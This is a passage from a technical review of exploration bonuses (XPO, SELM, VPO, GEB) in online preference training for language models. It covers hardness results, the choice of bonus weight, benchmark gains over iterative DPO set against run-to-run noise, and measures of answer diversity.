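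According to the theorem, no such method can use a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and also run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β) and 1/ε. The proof relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that some logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices. Since XPO needs only a polynomial number of labels, minimising its loss must be the hard part.

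The proof builds a logic problem into the features. Each answer corresponds to one clause of a formula, except an empty answer that provides no information about the reward. A linear softmax policy almost always gives the empty answer unless its weights θ encode a solution that satisfies many clauses. The method must therefore solve the logic problem before it can collect a useful comparison.

The theorem relies on a contrived set of features, so it doesn't show that gradient descent fails on ordinary prompts. It does rule out a general proof that XPO's loss is easy to minimise, and a better bonus would not change that.

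The same paper proposes a method, SpannerSampling, that avoids the obstacle by doing more work when it samples:

1. Draw many pairs from the reference policy, and request rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered.
2. Fit a linear reward, and ignore its estimates for pairs that are still too uncertain.
3. Draw further answers from the reference policy and accept each with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated reward.
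4. Label the accepted answers, refit the reward, and return to step 2.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε no larger than β, this takes on the order of d²/(βε) labels. The number of draws, however, is proportional to the largest ratio π*/π_ref. This ratio is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, not coverability, and it can reach exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, one accepted answer may take tens of thousands of draws, both during training and when the finished model answers a user.

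A variant that explores token by token can require far less computation. If the best policy makes each of 300 tokens twice as likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 2³⁰⁰, but the ratio for each token is only 2. However, this variant assumes that the best policy has linear next-token scores, which may not hold even when rewards are linear.

Small experiments suggest that exact minimisation isn't always necessary. In the simulations described earlier, Cen, Mei and colleagues took only 20 gradient steps per round, and the bonus still lowered regret in the long run. But their ten-answer problem used a β of 1, which may be large enough to make the loss convex.

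### There are many rounds, and theory sets α

XPO's theorem describes a method that collects one pair per round, whereas Xie and colleagues ran only three rounds with large batches. The guarantee still holds for large batches, but it says much less when there are few rounds. If we repeat the proof for K rounds, one term in the bound does not shrink with the batch size:

2 · V_max · √( C_cov / K ).

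With K = 3, V_max = 1 and C_cov = 2, this is about 1.6 before other constants, which is more than the full reward range when R_max = 1.

This term is justified because a few rounds can sample from only a few policies. Suppose there are a thousand candidate policies, and each nearly always gives a different answer. Three rounds sample from only the reference policy and two others, so no batch size lets the method try out all thousand unless the reference policy already gives all the answers. If it gives each one equally often, a first batch of 20,000 pairs contains every answer about 40 times. But then that batch does the exploring, before the bonus has affected any samples.

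A three-round run also wastes the bonus in its last update. The first two updates change which answers the method samples next, so later labels can correct their mistakes, but no labels follow the third update, which produces the final model. In a run of a thousand rounds, one unchecked optimistic policy hardly matters, and the theorem allows the method to return an earlier policy. In a short run, it would make sense to set α to zero for the last update.

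Cen, Mei and colleagues run simulations that are closer to the theory, with five pairs per round and hundreds of rounds. They state that batches of size M reduce VPO's regret bound by a factor of √M if α grows by the same factor. But the bound still contains exp(C/β), so at small β it may be too weak to be useful even with large batches.

The formula for α is also hard to use because it requires C_cov and log|Π|, which nobody knows, and a constant that the theorem does not specify. With β = 0.1, V_max = R_max = 1, 60,000 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and the constant set to 1, the formula gives an α of about 0.0001 if C_cov = 2 and log|Π| = 10. It gives 0.06 if C_cov = 22,000 and log|Π| is based on the count of 16-bit weights. Developers instead find α by trial, and the theorem doesn't cover the values they find.

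### The labeller defines the reward

Even if all these conditions hold, the theorems only bound regret under the reward that explains the labels, which can differ from the true reward. In the earlier example, suppose the labeller makes the same mistake as the fitted reward model and scores the rare answer C at 2. At β = 0.1, the policy that gives C 99.6% of the time then has zero regret, although its average true reward is less than 0.01.

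If the labeller's score is within e of the true reward for every answer, a policy within ε of the best by the labeller's reward is within ε + 2e of the best by the true one. But e has to cover unusual answers too. A passive method seldom samples answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives, so it may never sample one that fools the labeller. A working optimism bonus leads to such an answer being sampled sooner, just as it would for a good one.

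The guarantee is therefore most useful where labels are reliable, as when a formal proof checker supplies them and the labelling error e is close to zero. For open-ended conversation, the labeller is often a reward model fitted to ordinary answers, and its errors are probably largest on the unfamiliar answers that the bonus is meant to encourage.

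## Whether the bonuses raise benchmark scores

Real training runs don't meet the conditions of the theorems, so only experiments can show whether a bonus helps. In published experiments, models trained with XPO, SELM or VPO score far above their starting models, but iterative DPO without a bonus achieves most of the same improvement. The effect of the bonus is therefore measured by the margin over iterative DPO.

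Most of the evidence comes from chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0, which the COPO and DEPO experiments also used, has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 models both write the reference answers and judge the comparisons. The win rates below are again length-controlled. Arena-Hard makes similar comparisons on 500 difficult prompts. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. These benchmarks measure only the final model and don't account for the KL penalty, so they are a rough substitute for regret.

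### XPO on Llama-3-8B

Xie and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers and trained it for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. They sampled two answers per prompt and used a preference model, also built on Llama-3-8B, to pick the better one. They set β to 0.1, and their baseline was iterative DPO with the same set-up and α = 0.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school maths) |
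|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 23.27 → 23.68 → 27.33 | 19.2 → 20.1 → 24.9 | 77.79 → 72.10 → 72.93 |
| XPO, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 22.14 → 24.65 → 29.35 | 18.7 → 23.2 → 27.2 | 76.57 → 75.51 → 75.97 |
| DPO with best and worst of 8 answers | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

On AlpacaEval, XPO scores 20.3 points above the starting model and DPO scores 18.3 points above it, so the bonus adds 2.0 points. On Arena-Hard, the bonus adds 2.3 points.

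XPO scores slightly below DPO after the first round and above it after the second. Exploration could produce this pattern, since a bonus can't affect which answers get labels in the first round. However, XPO after two rounds still scores below DPO after three. If scores rise evenly within a round, XPO reaches DPO's final score with about 14% fewer comparisons on AlpacaEval and 19% fewer on Arena-Hard.

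XPO and DPO score about the same overall on the nine academic benchmarks, averaging 59.6 and 59.5. XPO scores higher on all five benchmarks in the main results, with its largest lead, 3.0 points, on GSM8K, but lower on all four in the appendix, including TruthfulQA by about 2 points.

The last row of the table shows a model that another group trained from the same starting point, sampling eight answers per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. It used four times as many answers as XPO and scores 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.1 points lower on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues take the comparable results as a sign that XPO needs less data. But plain DPO with two answers per prompt also beats the best-of-8 model on Arena-Hard, by 1.8 points, so the bonus can't explain all of the saving in data. On AlpacaEval, sampling eight answers adds 4.4 points to DPO's score, about twice as much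 as the bonus does.

The bonus in this experiment was extremely weak. Xie and colleagues set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third. The DPO loss's initial push on a preferred answer is β/2, or 0.05, which is 5,000 times as strong as the largest bonus. Even when the model already ranks a pair correctly by an implicit reward gap of 5, the DPO push is still 67 times as strong. Small pushes may add up in directions that the comparisons don't constrain, but it is not clear that they could add up to 2 points.

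Xie and colleagues confirm in the appendix that they drew both answers in each pair from the current policy, although they advise against doing so. They also caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates on either chat benchmark by 3 to 4 points, and the table shows only one run of each method.

### SELM and its lead over iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, with PairRM as the labeller. Zephyr-7B-SFT had learned only from example answers, while Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with human feedback. The table includes the VPO run by Cen, Mei and colleagues, which used nearly the same set-up.

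| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.01 | 22.92 |
| After a preliminary round of DPO | 15.41 | not used |
| DPO, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 20.53 → 22.12 → 22.19 | 30.89 → 33.91 → 33.17 |
| SELM, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 20.52 → 21.84 → 24.25 | 31.09 → 33.53 → 34.67 |
| VPO, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 22.53 → 21.84 → 22.15 | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues highlight gains of 16.24 points on Zephyr and 11.75 on Llama. A round of ordinary DPO before SELM begins accounts for 7.40 of the 16.24 points. After three rounds, SELM scores 2.06 points higher than iterative DPO on Zephyr and 1.50 points higher on Llama.

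SELM leads only after the last round. After the second, it is 0.3 to 0.4 points behind DPO on both models. Compared with DPO's best Llama model, which came from round 2, SELM's lead shrinks to 0.76 points. On MT-Bench, SELM scores 7.61 against DPO's 7.46 on Zephyr, and 8.25 against 8.18 on Llama. Its average over six academic benchmarks is 0.5 points higher than DPO's on Zephyr and 0.2 points higher on Llama.

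In direct comparisons on Zephyr, SELM also beat a DPO model trained on twice as much data. This is weaker evidence of sample efficiency than it sounds, because DPO had almost stopped improving by the third round and so gained little from the extra data.

Zhang and colleagues tested four values of α between 0.0001 and 0.005. On Zephyr, 0.0001 behaved almost exactly like DPO, very large values worked less well, and they chose 0.001. On Llama, they chose 0.0001, and the lead was 1.5 points even though the same value had made almost no difference on Zephyr. Llama may be more sensitive to the bonus, but chance would explain the lead equally well. XPO's strongest bonus was a tenth of the one used on Llama.

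A larger α also moved Zephyr's second-round answers toward higher rewards on held-out prompts. PairRM assigned those rewards and had also labelled the training data, so the result shows that a larger bonus helped the model write answers that PairRM scored higher. Those answers may not be better.

### VPO on summaries and on chat

Cen, Mei and colleagues first compared VPO with online DPO on summarising Reddit posts. The policy was PaLM 2-XXS, one of Google's small models, and the larger PaLM 2-XS labelled its answers. For π_cal, they used the buffer of earlier answers described above rather than the reference policy.

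VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than DPO's, especially with the larger α of 0.1, but it was higher later in training. Cen, Mei and colleagues suggest that VPO's more varied data delay learning at first and then improve coverage. In direct comparisons with online DPO, VPO also did better with α = 0.1 than with 0.01. A real effect should grow with the size of the bonus, at least up to a point. But the results appear only as charts, and two settings are too few to establish a trend when the win rates fluctuate.

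The chat experiment is less favourable to VPO. After three rounds, VPO scores 22.15 on AlpacaEval and DPO scores 22.19, although VPO leads on MT-Bench, 7.61 to 7.46. Cen, Mei and colleagues base their claim that VPO beats DPO on VPO's highest AlpacaEval score, 22.53, which is above DPO's highest. That score comes from the first round, before the bonus could have affected which answers got labels.

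The DPO figures come from Zhang and colleagues, not from a new run of the baseline, so small differences in set-up may also affect the result. There may be a copying error as well, because VPO's second-round length-controlled and ordinary win rates (21.84 and 18.78) are identical to SELM's, although the average answer lengths differ slightly.

VPO beat DPO on three models in offline training on multiple-choice science questions, and it kept its accuracy when DPO's fell after about 1,000 steps. But offline VPO reverses the sign of the bonus, so this result supports pessimism rather than optimism.

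### A comparison of all three methods

Li and colleagues compared SELM, XPO and VPO with DPO and with the three versions of their own General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). They ran each method for three rounds, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and from a Llama-3-8B model, and used an eight-billion-parameter reward model to label the answers. For the main test, they sampled 64 answers to each held-out UltraFeedback prompt and measured how often these beat the starting model's answers. They also reported the average reward.

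| Method | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: reward | Llama: win rate | Llama: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 0.7480 | 73.11 | 0.8050 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 0.7530 | 74.19 | 0.8126 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 0.7492 | 72.40 | 0.8119 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 0.7426 | 71.61 | 0.7971 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 0.7542 | 74.34 | 0.8156 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 0.7554 | 74.76 | 0.8102 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 0.7559 | 74.98 | 0.8080 |

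None of the three older methods beats DPO's win rate on both models. SELM is 0.9 points behind on Mistral and 1.1 ahead on Llama, while XPO and VPO are ahead on Mistral and behind on Llama. Across the six comparisons, the older methods average 0.1 points below DPO. SELM and XPO have higher rewards than DPO on both models, and VPO has lower rewards on both. In three of the six comparisons, the method with the higher win rate has the lower reward.

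Comparing SELM with XPO gives a rough estimate of the noise, because Li and colleagues write the two methods' bonuses as the same formula and use the same training procedure for every method. Yet XPO scores 2.2 points higher than SELM on Mistral and 1.8 points lower on Llama. Unless the two implementations differ in some important way, differences of about 2 points can arise by chance.

Li and colleagues' comparison includes an uncalibrated bonus that, by their Lemma 3.1, leaves the DPO loss unchanged under a KL penalty. Training with this bonus and a new seed would have directly measured how much scores vary between DPO runs. But its scores match DPO's in every digit, so the two rows apparently come from the same run.

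The GEB versions beat DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points in win rate and are also ahead in all twelve comparisons under two other divergences. The results are less consistent on AlpacaEval, where Li and colleagues tested only the Llama models and left out SELM, XPO and VPO. With the KL penalty, DPO scores 25.72 and the three GEB versions score 28.27, 26.10 and 24.90. The arctanh version, which has the highest win rate on the held-out prompts, has the lowest score on AlpacaEval. On 500 competition maths problems, all three versions beat DPO by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

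### Harder maths problems

Theory predicts that the bonuses help most when good answers are rare and labels are reliable. Li and colleagues created these conditions with Qwen2.5-7B and 17,000 maths problems. They removed about 5,000 problems that the model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. An automatic checker labelled each solution correct or incorrect, and each training pair contained one of each.

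The next table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

These are the largest gains over DPO that Li and colleagues report. On the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, GEB solves 46 to 54 more than DPO. The choice of test problems alone would give the difference a standard error of at most about 2.6 points, well below the observed 6.8 to 8.0. AIME has only 30 problems, so its similar percentage gains amount to fewer than two extra problems. More varied answers can also raise the rate of success within 16 attempts, even if a single attempt is no more likely to be correct.

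It isn't clear that exploration caused the improvement. The three bonuses behave very differently. The 1/π bonus pushes rare answers down the most at the start of training, as the three-answer example showed, yet it has the highest score on every test. All three bonuses apply only to rejected answers, which here are incorrect solutions. The extra penalty on known mistakes could help even if the model never sampled a new kind of solution.

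The weights are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used κ = 50 for the −π bonus and κ = 0.05 for 1/π. This thousandfold difference is far too small to offset the difference in scale between the two bonuses on long texts. The code may use an average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole text.

Li and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, in which the starting policy rarely gave the best one. GEB found the best answer, but DPO settled on a worse one. Like the two-answer example, the simulation leaves out generalisation between answers, so it doesn't show how often a language model would have this problem.

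### Whether the leads exceed the noise

A 2-point lead on AlpacaEval is about the size of the random error. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 29%, one model's score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but training adds more error because a different random seed changes both the sampled answers and the final weights.

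If separate runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the seed differences that Xie and colleagues describe would be fairly unusual, though not rare. With two identical methods, a particular one would lead by at least 2 points in about one comparison in six. It would take about five runs of each method for a true gain of 2 points to reach twice its standard error. Zhang and colleagues average their chat results over three runs, but they don't say whether they trained three models or evaluated one model three times, and they give no spread. Li and colleagues report one figure for each method.

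The results from other groups reported earlier slightly support the claim that the bonuses raise scores. SELM scored 1.1 points higher than DPO in Bai and colleagues' runs on a fifth of the data. In the DEPO experiments, XPO scored 2.1 points higher than online DPO, and Chen and colleagues' POPO scored 4.0 points higher. Both groups were promoting newer methods and had no reason to favour these older bonuses.

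Bai and colleagues' full-data figures for DPO and SELM match those of Zhang and colleagues, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The same DPO result on Zephyr, 22.19, is therefore the baseline for SELM, VPO and COPO. If that run scored low by chance, all three methods look better than they should.

The six AlpacaEval leads for XPO, SELM and VPO, including those measured by Bai and colleagues and in the DEPO experiments, average about 1.5 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of this average is about 0.9. A real gain of a point or two is therefore plausible, but the data don't rule out zero gain. The true gain is probably below the average, because researchers are more likely to publish a method when its first results look good. The average of −0.1 in Li and colleagues' comparison, which used a different test, also suggests a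 small effect.

### Answer length, judges and tuning

Longer answers don't explain SELM's lead over DPO. With Zephyr, SELM's answers average 1,694 characters and DPO's 1,717. With Llama, they average 1,948 and 1,930. Length matters much more for the gain over the starting model, because Zephyr's answers averaged 916 characters before training. The length correction may not remove the whole effect. Xie and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so part of XPO's lead on Arena-Hard could come from longer answers.

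The choice of judge affects how much a score means. AlpacaEval uses a different judge from the model that labelled the training data, so a policy that has only learned its labeller's mistakes shouldn't gain much there. Li and colleagues name only one reward model, which apparently both labelled the training pairs and scored the held-out answers, so their main comparison can't distinguish better answers from answers that score well because of that model's errors. Xie and colleagues defend chat benchmarks because they agree about 90% with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. That agreement is across models of very different quality, so it doesn't show that a judge can reliably detect a difference of 2 points.

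Tuning can favour either SELM or DPO. Zhang and colleagues tuned the number of rounds, batch size, learning rate and method of updating the pairs for DPO, then reused those settings for SELM. This makes the DPO baseline unusually strong, and SELM might do better with its own settings. But they also tried four values of α and kept the one with the highest average reward on held-out prompts, which gave SELM four chances at a lucky run.

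In the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) experiments, Li and colleagues tried five values of κ and kept the best, which could produce much of the apparent consistency of their results. Across two models and three divergences, all 18 GEB win rates are higher than the matching DPO baseline. If the bonuses had no effect and each win rate came from one run, this would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments. If each win rate were instead the best of five runs on the same test, it would happen about once in eight. Li and colleagues don't say whether they chose κ on the test they report, so the second figure is a worst case.

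All the open models in these online experiments have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, and PaLM 2 is from 2023. A stronger model may already give good answers often enough for ordinary sampling to find them, and a bonus would then add less. But a bonus might help more on problems that the stronger model still almost never solves. None of the four papers tests a model large or recent enough to show which effect is stronger.

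## Whether the bonuses change what models generate

Testing for exploration requires examining the sampled answers, because exploration and benchmark scores can each increase without the other. A bonus might make the answers less likely under the reference policy, more varied in wording, or different in substance, and it might make their labels more informative about the reward. Any one of these changes can happen without the others.

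For example, suppose a prompt asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the reference policy nearly always gives the textbook proof. The same proof in rhyming couplets would be rare, but only its wording would differ. A proof from unique factorisation would differ in substance, but labelling it would add little information about the reward if earlier comparisons show that annotators rate all valid proofs equally.

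| What might change | Ways to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity under π_ref | log π_ref of sampled answers | Longer answers are rarer |
| Variety of wording | Entropy, distinct-n, self-BLEU | Paraphrases and nonsense count as variety |
| Difference in substance | Number of distinct correct solutions, distance between embeddings | Embeddings may also reflect style |
| Uncertainty about the reward | Disagreement between plausible reward models, error on held-out comparisons | The models may share the same mistake |

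### Rarity under the reference policy

Li and colleagues plot log π_ref for answers sampled in the last round of training under the KL penalty. All three versions of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) produce more answers with a low reference probability than DPO does. The charts give no averages, and they don't include XPO, VPO or SELM.

A lower log π_ref can have two causes. Averaged over the policy's own answers,

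−E_π[ log π_ref(y|x) ] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where H(π) = −E_π[ log π(y|x) ] is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. Answers can therefore become rarer because the policy gives more kinds of answer, or because it has moved to a few answers that the reference policy seldom gives. The earlier example, in which the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, shows the difference.

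| Policy | Average log π_ref | Entropy | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Gives C 20% of the time | −1.41 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Always gives C | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The policy that always gives C has the rarest answers and no variety at all.

Length also affects log π_ref. If the average token has a probability of 0.8, ten extra tokens make an answer about nine times less likely. Li and colleagues report neither the entropy nor the length of the answers, so the shift in log π_ref could come from greater variety, a larger departure from the reference policy, longer answers, or a mix of these.

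Zhang, Yu and colleagues' analysis of SELM has a similar gap. The higher implicit rewards of SELM's sampled answers, discussed earlier, may reflect a larger KL(π ‖ π_ref), but they don't measure entropy. The charts of PairRM rewards can't show variety either, because they use greedy sampling, which gives one answer per prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise in these rewards from round to round as early exploration followed by exploitation, but the rewards would also rise if the model simply improved with training.

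### Variety of wording

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Li and colleagues calculated it for the answers from the last round under the KL penalty.

| Method | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0189 | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 |
| GEB, −π | 0.0192 | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 |
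| GEB, 1/π | 0.0191 | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 0.0192 | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 |

Li and colleagues conclude that GEB produces more diverse samples. However, the largest increase over DPO is only 1.6%, and the −π bonus slightly lowers distinct-2 and distinct-3. In an appendix, they repeat the win-rate tests of DPO and GEB five times and find standard deviations of about 1 point, but they give only one set of distinct-n values, so the small differences in distinct-n may be due to chance.

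Distinct-n can change much more than this. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) tests two versions of a method that drops DPO's implicit reward and adds no optimism bonus. Distinct-1 rises from 0.018 with DPO to 0.023 and 0.025 with the two versions, and distinct-2 rises from 0.29 to 0.33 and 0.35, increases of 14% to 39%. The prompts and sampling differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the comparison is only rough.

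Li and colleagues calculate distinct-n over pooled answers to different prompts, so much of the variety comes from the prompts. The values also depend on the amount of text, since common words recur more often in a larger collection. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), distinct-1 is the share of different words within a single answer, which measures repetition within that answer rather than variety between answers.

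A better test samples many answers to the same prompt. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) samples 25 answers to each of 200 prompts and reports entropy, distinct-n and self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the answers share, so a lower value means more variety. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, self-BLEU falls from 0.93 for DPO to 0.90 and 0.88. XPO, VPO and SELM seem to have no published measurements of this kind.

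None of these measures distinguishes useful new answers from nonsense, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate answers from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under the KL penalty, DPO averaged 1.24 and the GEB versions averaged 1.08, 1.32 and 1.19. The bonuses don't seem to make answers less coherent. However, an average above 1 is surprisingly poor for ordinary DPO answers, so the ratings may not be a reliable measure of coherence.

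### Different solutions to hard problems

The strongest evidence that the bonuses change the substance of what models generate is the experiment described earlier, in which Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. On average across the three test sets, the model solved 56.94% of problems within 16 attempts (Pass@16) when trained with DPO, and 61.87% to 62.75% when trained with the GEB versions.

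Rare solutions and reliable labels make this a favourable case for a bonus, but the selected problems aren't all extremely hard. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, there is still a 64% chance that it fails both attempts and the problem is selected. Each training pair needs one correct solution, so a problem with no correct samples contributes nothing to training. Li and colleagues don't report how many of these problems gain their first correct solution in a later round, which would be the most direct sign of exploration.

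Pass@16 is itself an indirect measure. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Raising the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 4% to 6% raises Pass@16 from 48% to 63%, even if every success uses the same method as before. Average Pass@16 also depends on how the successes are distributed across problems. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both average 50% accuracy on a single attempt, but the first has a Pass@16 of 50% and the second nearly 100%.

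A higher Pass@16 means the model is more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but that answer may still use an idea the starting model sometimes produces. To rule this out, we would at least need the starting model's success rate over many more attempts.

The comparison with the starting model matters because training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* finds that reinforcement learning usually improves Pass@k for small k, but that exploration is needed to improve or even preserve the starting model's rate at larger k. Li and colleagues don't report Qwen2.5-7B's own Pass@16 or the trained models' single-attempt accuracy, so it's unclear whether GEB found new solutions or preserved ones that DPO training made less likely.

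Part of the gain may also come from the extra penalty on rejected answers. In all nine comparisons in Li and colleagues' chat experiments, applying the bonus only to rejected answers gave a higher win rate than applying it to all answers. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on which answers the bonus makes less likely.

Some recent methods measure or reward differences in substance more directly. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates Pass@k, average accuracy and the discovery of distinct correct solutions separately. In *ExTra* (2026), a small model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the training reward increases when a correct answer differs from earlier ones. Wrong answers get no novelty reward, because otherwise the model could earn it by making new mistakes.

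Both methods use reinforcement learning, but researchers could apply the same measurements to answers from XPO, VPO or SELM. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* also reports that its bonus makes answers look much more novel under the starting model. That bonus estimates novelty explicitly from hidden states, so the result doesn't show that lowering log π on familiar answers has the same effect.

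### Whether the new labels reduce uncertainty

A label is informative when plausible reward models disagree about the result of the comparison. The expected information from one label is

h(average predicted win probability) − average of h(predicted win probability),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If two equally plausible reward models predict win probabilities of 90% and 10%, a label provides 0.53 bits on average. If both predict 50%, it provides no information about which model is right, although nobody can predict the label.

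Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that ten directions in their feature space account for 62% of the variation in XPO's comparisons, compared with 69% for DPO and 59% for DEPO. This suggests that XPO's comparisons are a little more varied than DPO's.

However, the effective dimension reported for XPO, 75% of the maximum, is inconsistent with the 62%, just as DPO's two figures are inconsistent with each other. More varied features also don't guarantee more information about the reward, because random changes in style would vary the features even if annotators ignored style.

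A more direct test would be to train the same kind of reward model on the pairs each method collected, then compare the models' errors on the same held-out comparisons. Those comparisons would have to include answers that are rare under the reference policy, because a reward model can be accurate on common answers and still misjudge rare ones.

### Simulations with known rewards

In a simulation, the researcher knows every reward and so can measure regret. In the simulations by Cen, Mei and colleagues described earlier, the bonus raised regret slightly at first and lowered it later, as we would expect if the early exploration produced useful information.

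Their ten-answer problem doesn't test whether a method can find a rare answer, though. They draw the answers' rewards and the scores that determine the reference policy uniformly between 0 and 1. Every answer therefore has a reference probability between about 4% and 23%, so ordinary sampling soon tries them all. With β = 1, even a policy that always equals the reference has a regret of at most 1/8 per round, and typically about 0.04.

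Cen, Mei and colleagues' second problem has 50 answers and a two-dimensional prompt. A fixed neural network turns the prompt and answer into features, and the reward is linear in those features. This lets the policy generalise between answers, which is more realistic than having to learn each answer separately. But they used β = 5 for this problem, so the penalty was even stronger.

By contrast, in the simulation by Li and colleagues, GEB finds a rare best answer and DPO does not. Each of the 1,000 answers has its own adjustable score, and the policy draws 64 answers in each of 5,000 iterations. DPO never samples the best answer in its 320,000 draws.

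DPO fails partly because each answer has a separate score. A DPO update raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, but leaves the scores of unsampled answers unchanged. Each of the three bonuses lowers the score of the answer it applies to and slightly raises all the others, so the best answer can gain probability before the policy has sampled it. In a language model, plain DPO can also raise an unsampled answer's probability, because answers share weights.

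### How the size of the bonus matters

If α is too small, the bonus can't noticeably change the policy within a normal training run. Suppose each answer in the three-answer example has its own score and training uses a step size of 1. The bonus amplifies a small initial change in C's score, but with α = 0.00001 it takes about 10 million steps to multiply that change by 2.7. A language model's weights behave differently, so this doesn't predict the length of a real run, but it shows why a bonus that matters at the exact minimum of the loss may do very little in practice.

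If α is too large, the bonus overrides the comparisons. Suppose all answers have equal true rewards, so the reference policy is already the best policy, and the pairs come from that policy. Let v be the variance of the implicit reward after a small change to the policy. With XPO's weighting, the change raises the DPO loss by v/4 per pair, while the bonus lowers the combined loss by αv/(2β²). The best policy can therefore be a minimum of the combined loss only if

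α ≤ β²/2.

Above this limit, the trained policy favours some answers over others even if every comparison is a tie, and collecting more pairs doesn't correct this preference. The limit is 0.005 at β = 0.1 and 0.00005 at β = 0.01. The largest α in XPO's language-model experiment was 0.00001 at β = 0.1, which is 1/500 of the limit for that β.

With VPO's weighting, the comparisons in the same example outweigh the bonus once there are more than 2α/β pairs. A bonus that starts too strong and then fades could produce the higher early regret and lower later regret seen in the simulations.

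For GEB, Li and colleagues find stable performance when the ratio of the bonus to the main loss is between 0.000001 and 0.01. Larger bonuses reduce performance, and smaller ones give about the same results as DPO. Stability over this 10,000-fold range is surprising because the strength of the bonus's push is proportional to its weight κ. The ratio is an imperfect guide for choosing κ, since adding a constant to the bonus changes the ratio without affecting training.

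Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested four values of α for DEPO, and the second largest worked best. They conclude that increasing α from zero improves performance, but they didn't include zero in this test. With either the smallest or the largest α, DEPO had lower win rates and average rewards than plain DPO in both of their settings. The largest α may have made the bonus too strong. But DEPO with a very weak bonus should perform about as well as plain DPO, so the result for the smallest α probably reflects chance or some other difference between the runs.
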